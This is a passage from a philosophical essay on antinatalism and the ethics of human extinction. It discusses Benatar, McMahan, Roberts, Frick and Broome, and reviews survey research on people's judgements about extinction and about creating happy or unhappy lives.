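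Benatar describes how common serious suffering is to show what people leave out. Trisel had quoted a World Health Organization study in which 22% of primary care patients had suffered persistent pain in the previous year, and had found it reassuring that the other 78% had not. Benatar points out that the figure covers only one year, and that the chance of such pain over a lifetime is much higher. He cites estimates that more than 116 million Americans have pain lasting from weeks to years, and that morphine and codeine are almost unavailable in over 150 countries. But these figures cover only the bad side of life. To judge whether lives are bad overall, we would also need to know how much friendship, love and interesting work offset the pain.

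Benatar judges how good human lives are by comparing them with a perfect life, and by that standard they are short, painful and ignorant. Trisel thinks we should compare them only with lives that the laws of nature allow. Benatar answers that a teacher can mark essays out of 100 and still set one threshold for a pass and another for a first. But the scale does not determine where either threshold should be. When Benatar suggests that only a perfect life is worth starting, he relies on the basic asymmetry, so his second argument is less independent of the first than he says.

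Benatar also has an argument from risk, which doesn't depend on the average life being bad. He argues that any child might suffer terribly, so parents are playing Russian roulette with someone else's life. Smilansky replies that people accept considerable risks all the time. But they accept those risks for themselves, and a child has no say in being born. The risk argument is a serious argument against having children, but it does less to show that extinction would be better, since it could be wrong to impose a gamble on someone even if most people who face it do well.

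### How humanity should end

Benatar thinks the ideal number of future people is zero. He distinguishes "killing-extinction", in which something kills the members of a species until none remain, from "dying-extinction", in which they die naturally without replacing themselves. He favours the second because it cuts nobody's life short. He also thinks people should have a legal right to reproduce, at least for now, even though he believes reproducing is wrong.

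Benatar thinks that coming into existence is a serious harm, but he does not conclude that we should end lives, because a life can be worth continuing even if it was not worth starting. People who exist usually have a strong interest in continuing to live, whereas people who never exist have no interest in existing. For example, he thinks that lacking a limb is a reason not to start a life, but clearly not a reason to end one. His basic asymmetry does not imply that lives should be ended, because death can deprive a person of future pleasures, and the absence of those pleasures is then bad.

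Christopher Belshaw objects that if future pain is a reason not to start a life, it is also a reason to end a life that still has such pain ahead. Benatar can agree that it is a reason but say that the person's interest in living usually outweighs it. He has more trouble explaining why that interest should count for so much if people want to live partly because they overrate their lives. He answers that a life may be worse than it seems and still be worth continuing, and that a fear of death matters even if it is irrational. But the more good he finds in continuing to live, the harder it is to maintain that even the best lives are very bad.

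Benatar wants extinction to come sooner because each new generation adds more people whom existence harms. If every couple had three children, one couple would have 88,572 descendants over ten generations. The number of lives matters more to him than the date. He imagines an asteroid that will make the Earth uninhabitable in twelve years. At the birth rates of 2006, there would be about a billion more people by then. If people had children at half that rate, the asteroid could arrive twelve years later and the total would be no higher. He does not want extinction to come immediately, because that would be worse for the people now alive.

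A sudden end to births would also hurt existing people. As the population aged, there would be too few younger adults to support everyone else, and the last survivors might have no company. Benatar therefore considers "phased extinction", in which people keep having some children, for example at three-quarters of the replacement rate, so that fewer people are left to face the end. In his view, existence would harm these children, but their presence would make many other lives less bad.

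Whether easing the decline of existing people could justify creating new ones depends on how we weigh one person's harm against another's. If we should minimise total harm, births are permissible whenever they prevent more harm than they cause. But creating people to ease our own decline might use them merely as a means, somewhat like taking a healthy person's kidney without consent because someone else needs it more. In that case, the births would have to prevent far more harm than they caused, or might be wrong however much they prevented. Benatar does not choose between these views, and is unsure whether phased extinction would be justified in practice on either. He is sure that parents today cannot use this argument to justify having children, since the problem it addresses would arise only if the population were falling very fast or had already become very small.

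Quillette's *The Anti-Natalist Paradox* (2018) objects that Benatar treats the final people as a single block, although access to the essentials of life varies enormously around the world. The criticism is reasonable, because a shortage of workers and carers would probably be worst for those who already have least, and a total of harms does not show who bears them. But it applies to how humanity might die out, not to the claim that an empty world would be better. Benatar can also reply that humanity will die out eventually anyway, so continuing to have children would spare the present generation the hardship of being the last only by leaving it to a later one.

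## Tests against imagined choices and surveyed judgements

The hardships of a last generation make it difficult to tell what anyone thinks of an empty world itself. The British philosopher Jonathan Glover imagined a pill that removes them. It makes everyone who takes it as well off as possible, but also infertile, so if the whole population takes it, the present generation flourishes and has no successors. Roberts gives the choice some numbers:

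| | Many people refuse the pill | Everyone takes the pill |
|---|---|---|
| Existing people | 8 | 10 |
| Many future people | 10 | Never exist |

An antinatalist will favour taking the pill, which benefits the living and creates nobody. Roberts's principles also favour taking it, because refusing leaves each existing person 2 units worse off, while if everyone takes the pill, nobody who exists is worse off than they could have been. McMahan thinks taking the pill would make things worse, even though it is better for everyone alive. He infers that the explanation must refer to the future people who would have had good lives.

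Roberts doubts that we can imagine the case properly, because it is hard to believe that people would be better off if they could neither have a baby nor enjoy anyone else's. She is willing to set this doubt aside for the sake of argument. But a reader who recoils from the pill may be reacting to what living people would lose, which a person-affecting view can take into account.

### The argument from parity

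McMahan's argument from parity starts from the half of the procreation asymmetry that nearly everyone accepts. If a child would be miserable, its misery counts against creating it, even though the child does not yet exist. McMahan argues that, by the same reasoning, a child's happiness should count in favour of creating it. Heyd can avoid this conclusion because he rejects the claim about misery. But he must then say that a child's own prospects give us no reason not to create it, even if it would spend decades in agony, and McMahan finds that impossible to believe.

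Belshaw tries to block the argument by claiming that we have no reason to produce pleasure unless somebody desires it, whereas suffering is bad whether or not anybody desires to avoid it. McMahan (2024), in *Thou Shalt Not Create; But If Thou Dost, Thou Shalt Kill?*, replies that if we could ensure, without sacrificing anything, that an infant with no desires about the distant future would have a much better life at 30, we would have a reason to do so. This is a good objection to Belshaw, but the infant already exists, so the example does not show that we have a reason to create anyone.

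Roberts agrees with McMahan that existence can benefit the happy child, but she holds that a loss counts only in an outcome where the person who bears it exists. The miserable child's loss counts because that child exists to suffer it, while the happy child's loss does not count because it occurs only if that child never exists. She illustrates the difference with a kitten that she is holding and could save from a horrible fate. She does not think that creating another, happy kitten, or even twenty, could make up for abandoning it.

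Frick replies that McMahan's reasoning treats well-being as something to be promoted, so that more of it is always better. On his account, our reasons to give people good lives are conditional on their existence. He compares having children with making promises. Someone who makes a promise has a reason to keep it, and someone who knows they would break a promise has a reason not to make it, but nobody needs to make promises just to increase the number of kept promises. Narveson used the same comparison against Smart, but in that argument it assumed what Smart denied. Frick uses it only to show that the asymmetry has a familiar structure and is not an arbitrary exception.

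Neither reply proves that the happiness of a life gives us no reason to create it. Roberts says only that McMahan cannot assume her principle is false without begging the question. A practice that Broome describes, in a passage Frick quotes, gives neutrality some support. When we judge the value of making roads safer, we count the well-being of the people whose lives are saved but ignore the well-being of all their descendants, which is usually far greater in total. If new happy lives mattered as much as benefits to existing people, ignoring the descendants would be an enormous mistake.

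### Broome's objection to neutrality

Broome nevertheless argued against neutrality for many years. Suppose a person could be absent, exist with a well-being of 5, or exist with a well-being of 8, and nobody else is affected. If adding a happy person leaves the world exactly as good as before, then the world with the person at 5 and the world with the person at 8 are each as good as the world without them. It follows that these two worlds are equally good, which is false, because the second is better for the person and worse for nobody.

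Roberts avoids the problem by holding that adding a happy person is sure to be neutral only if no other available outcome would be better for that person. When all three options are available, existing at 8 is as good as never existing, but existing at 5 is worse than both.

The drawback is that how two outcomes compare can depend on whether a third is available. Suppose a couple can have a child only at wellbeing level 5, which is as good as having no child. A doctor then discovers a treatment that would raise the child to level 8. Having the child at 5 is now worse than having no child, although nothing in either outcome has changed. This is plausible as a criticism of parents who would refuse the treatment, but less plausible as a claim about how good the outcomes are. Frick also accepts that adding an option can change how two others compare.

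The restriction matters for extinction because hardly any real future will be the best available one for everybody in it. Roberts's neutrality, applied strictly, would seldom imply that continuing is as good as dying out. She has proposed a looser version in which better alternatives don't count if they are morally impermissible, such as those that would require mistreating someone else.

The other way to avoid the contradiction is to treat the worlds with and without the new person as incomparable rather than equally good. Existing at welfare level 5 and existing at level 8 can then both be incomparable with never existing, while 8 remains better than 5. How two worlds compare doesn't depend on what other options are available, but a neutral addition can now cancel a harm.

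Suppose that one person is alone at level 10. Neutrality implies that adding a second person at level 5 does not make things worse. Most people would think it better still to have the first person at 9 and the second at 8 than to have them at 10 and 5, since one person loses 1 unit and the other gains 3. If so, this last outcome is better than one that is not worse than the original, so it cannot be worse than the original either. The first person's loss therefore does not make the result worse, even though the addition was supposed to be neutral. Broome calls this kind of neutrality greedy, because it is "able to swallow up bad things and neutralize them".

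### The distant planet

McMahan next imagines a distant planet that we could populate with a vast number of people. Most would have lives well worth living (level 10 in Roberts's version), but it is statistically certain that a smaller number would have miserable lives (level -10). If misery counts against creating people and happiness does not count in favour, it seems that we must leave the planet empty. The same reasoning, applied to the Earth, threatened to turn Narveson's view of extinction into Benatar's. McMahan thinks the case refutes the claim that happiness does not count.

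Mogensen replies that this reasoning assumes that something bad plus something neutral must be bad overall. That would be true if adding happy people were exactly as good as not adding them. But if the two outcomes are incomparable, the neutral additions can cancel out the misery, so the combination need not be bad overall.

For example, suppose that one planet would have 90 people with a welfare of 10 and 10 people at -10, while another would have 100 people at 1. If neutrality applies to groups, the second planet, where everyone is mildly happy, is not worse than an empty one. Anyone who thinks the unequal planet is better than the mildly happy one, perhaps because its average welfare is 8 instead of 1, must then conclude that it is not worse than an empty planet either. Someone who thinks that no amount of happiness for 90 people can make up for the misery of 10 will deny that the unequal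 planet is better, and can still conclude that it should stay empty.

Greedy neutrality therefore lets Narveson deny that a populated world is better than an empty one without having to welcome extinction. But it is awkward for anyone who accepts neutrality out of concern for existing people, because creating happy people could also neutralise harms to those already alive.

Roberts instead considers the prospects of each possible person. With the same numbers, each has a 90% chance of a life at 10 and a 10% chance of a life at -10, which is a good gamble on average. She compares this with a parent whose existing child will have a lifetime well-being of 0 unless the parent takes a risk. The risk will probably help the child greatly but might leave it with a life not worth living. She thinks that if the parent may take that risk, we may populate the planet. In her view, the choice is justified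 because it offers each person good prospects, not because the happiness of some compensates for the misery of others.

The comparison is imperfect because the existing child needs help, while a possible person does not need to be created. Roberts thinks it is permissible to populate the planet, but that the resulting world, with its miserable people, is worse than one in which the planet stays empty. Applied to the Earth, her view implies that people may go on having children even if extinction would be the better outcome. Her ranking of outcomes is closer to Benatar's than to Narveson's.

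### How strong a reason to create happy people?

If these replies fail and happiness does count, the next question is how much. McMahan ranks four kinds of reasons from strongest to weakest: not to harm someone who will exist anyway, not to create someone whose life contains an equal harm, to benefit someone who will exist anyway, and to create someone whose life contains an equal benefit. This ranking is still asymmetric, but it gives happy lives some weight.

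McMahan admits that his view has unwelcome implications. Since harms weigh more than benefits on his view, it could be wrong to create a person whose life would be only slightly worth living. Creating enough such people might then be worse than creating one person whose life would not be worth living. Philosophers call this a sadistic conclusion, and McMahan thinks he may be able to avoid it.

He also faces a dilemma about extinction, which Roberts quotes from his unpublished paper *Human Extinction and the Morality of Procreation*. If our reason to create a happy person is weak, our reason to prevent extinction is weaker than many people believe. If it is strong enough to explain why extinction would be so terrible, it also gives people a duty to have children far more often than most of us would accept.

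The number of possible future people may resolve this problem. The burden of raising a child could easily outweigh a weak reason to have one, but an enormous number of weak reasons could still add up to a strong case against extinction. If creating a happy person mattered only a thousandth as much as saving a life, then creating Sagan's 500 trillion future people would matter as much as saving 500 billion lives, about sixty times the present population. But Roberts worries that the same arithmetic could justify making everyone alive much worse off for a tiny chance that the species will survive forever.

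Frick avoids the dilemma because his case against extinction does not depend on the happiness of future people. He accepts neutrality about happy lives, but in a 2017 paper he argues that humanity itself is valuable and that we have reason to preserve it. Someone can likewise want to save an old language without thinking that the world needs more languages. Preserving humanity requires enough people to have children, but not as many children as possible. So even if Narveson is right about happy lives, extinction may still be bad. To rule that out, Narveson also needs the more general claim that nothing can be bad unless it is bad for someone, which Frick can reject.

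Frick's position also has difficulties. Heyd would ask for whom humanity is valuable once nobody is left. It is also unclear what we should preserve because, as Mogensen points out, anyone who wants to conserve humanity as it exists may not count radically altered descendants as a continuation of it. And we would still have to weigh the value of humanity against the misery of future people, but Frick's principle provides no way to compare them.

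### What surveys find about extinction

Philosophers on all sides of these arguments appeal to what seems obvious, and psychologists have begun to test how many people share those judgements. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, asked 183 Americans whether human extinction would be bad, and 78% said yes. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, asked about extinction within the next hundred years and let people answer "neither good nor bad". In a sample of 185 Americans, 69% called it bad, 7% called it good and 25% chose neither. The figures were 66%, 7% and 27% in a second sample of 251 Americans, and 70%, 9% and 21% among 143 people in China.

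The view that extinction is neither good nor bad is therefore a minority view but not a rare one. Most participants pictured a catastrophe full of suffering, so their answers do not clearly separate going extinct from being extinct. However, Coleman and colleagues also found that people on average still considered painless extinction bad. The reasons participants endorsed most strongly included the loss of all human progress, a duty to protect future generations, and the pain of those who would die. The loss of progress is closer to Frick's concern than to a concern for the happiness of possible people.

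Schubert and colleagues adapted Parfit's comparison of peace with two wars to test whether people see a further loss in extinction. They described three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and a catastrophe that kills everyone. Participants who ranked no catastrophe best and extinction worst, as expected, then said which was worse, the step from no catastrophe to 80% killed or the step from 80% to everyone. People who see a further loss in extinction, as Parfit did, would choose the second step.

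Other participants saw altered versions. In one, the catastrophe sterilised people instead of killing them, and in another it killed zebras. A third included a reminder to think about the long-term consequences, and in a fourth, humanity would have a very long future without war, crime or depression if it survived. The table gives the percentage who thought the second step was worse, among 1,251 British and 855 American participants divided between the versions.

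| Version | British | American |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths, no further information | 23% | 19% |
| Sterilisation | 47% | 29% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% |
| Reminder of long-term consequences | 50% | 39% |
| Very good long future | 77% | 67% |

Most people thus answered the basic question as an equivalence theorist would, but many of them may not have been thinking about the future. When Schubert and colleagues described an excellent future, large majorities gave Parfit's answer, including 77% of Oxford students, compared with 37% of those who heard nothing about the future. Among people who considered reducing the risk of extinction and similar catastrophes the most important cause, 24 of 28 gave Parfit's answer even without the description.

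Sterilisation is the closest of these cases to the childless world, but it takes away a choice that many people value. The difference between the American result and the result for the basic version was also not statistically significant. The researchers asked the second question only of people who had ranked extinction worst, so the percentages leave out anyone who, like Benatar, might prefer an empty world.

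### What surveys find about happy and unhappy lives

Caviola, Althaus and colleagues tested neutrality directly in *Population ethical intuitions* (2022). They asked 157 Americans to imagine a world of a million people whose lives were exactly neutral, then rate how adding one person would change it, from 1 (much worse) to 7 (much better), with 4 meaning equally good. The average rating was 5.06 for adding an extremely happy person and 3.08 for an extremely unhappy one. Participants thus judged that the happy person improved the world about as much as the unhappy one worsened it, contrary to both neutrality and the procreation asymmetry.

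A second experiment, with 369 Americans, produced the same pattern. In an empty world, the averages were 5.64 for a happy person and 2.38 for an unhappy one. In a world of ten billion people, they were 4.74 and 3.14.

These averages do not show how many people accept neutrality. An average of 5.06 could mean that almost everyone sees a slight improvement, or that some see a large one and others see none. An evaluator for The Unjournal, which publishes reviews of existing research, made a similar complaint. Another evaluator, Stijn Bruers, had only weak confidence in the result, because people might answer differently if they had other populations to choose from. David Reinstein, who summarised the reviews, searched for follow-up studies of the same question and found none.

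Schubert and colleagues had also asked whether the world gets better when a happy person comes into existence. The average answer was 4.45 on a similar scale, not far above the midpoint. People who thought it does were more likely to think extinction bad, but the correlation was weak.

Other questions produced a stronger aversion to suffering. Caviola and colleagues asked what share of a population would have to be happy for its existence to be better than its non-existence. When happiness felt like falling in love and unhappiness like torture, the average answer was about 76%. When both were mild and equally intense, the average fell to 62%, and the most common answer was 51%. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Popular views of population ethics imply a priority on preventing worst-case outcomes* reports that when people were asked about pushing a button to create a new world, they wanted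 roughly 100 happy lives for each unhappy one, a standard that a population with nine happy people for each miserable one would not meet, though it would exceed both of the earlier averages.

People also do not consistently want as many happy lives as possible. In another experiment by Caviola and colleagues, participants preferred a happy civilisation of 10,000 to one of 1,000, but preferred one of a billion to one of ten billion, even though the researchers had ruled out overcrowding and shortages. This result weakens defences of the total view that appeal to common sense.

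Frick prefers to state the procreation asymmetry in terms of reasons, and survey questions about a single couple are closer to that version. According to Caviola and colleagues, nearly 75% of participants in an earlier study of this kind thought that a child's expected suffering and expected happiness were both relevant to whether a couple should have it, and only 15% thought that suffering alone was. Aaron (2022), in *Reply to Spears's 'The Asymmetry of Population Ethics'*, argues that confounding factors make the study invalid. For example, participants might think a happy child would be good for its parents, a benefit Narveson would count too. The economist Spears (2022) defends the study in *Reply to Aaron*, accepting that it covers only one time, place and population but maintaining that how people respond to the asymmetry is an empirical question.

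The way a question is asked can change how much priority people appear to give to reducing the risk of extinction. In one of Coleman and colleagues' American samples, 63% agreed that it should be society's very highest priority. When the other sample ranked it against seven other issues, it came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order.

Surveys are still relevant to arguments that rely on common judgements. Benatar supports his basic asymmetry by saying that it explains what most people already believe, and defenders of neutrality often say that it is intuitive. Both claims now look less secure, at least as descriptions of the people surveyed. But someone can think that a happy child would make the world better and still deny that anyone has a duty to have one, so the ratings of imaginary worlds do not count against the common belief that there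 is no such duty. The popularity of a judgement also does not make it true. McMahan suspects that our ordinary beliefs about creating people are inconsistent. If they are, even a perfect survey would record some beliefs that we ought to give up.
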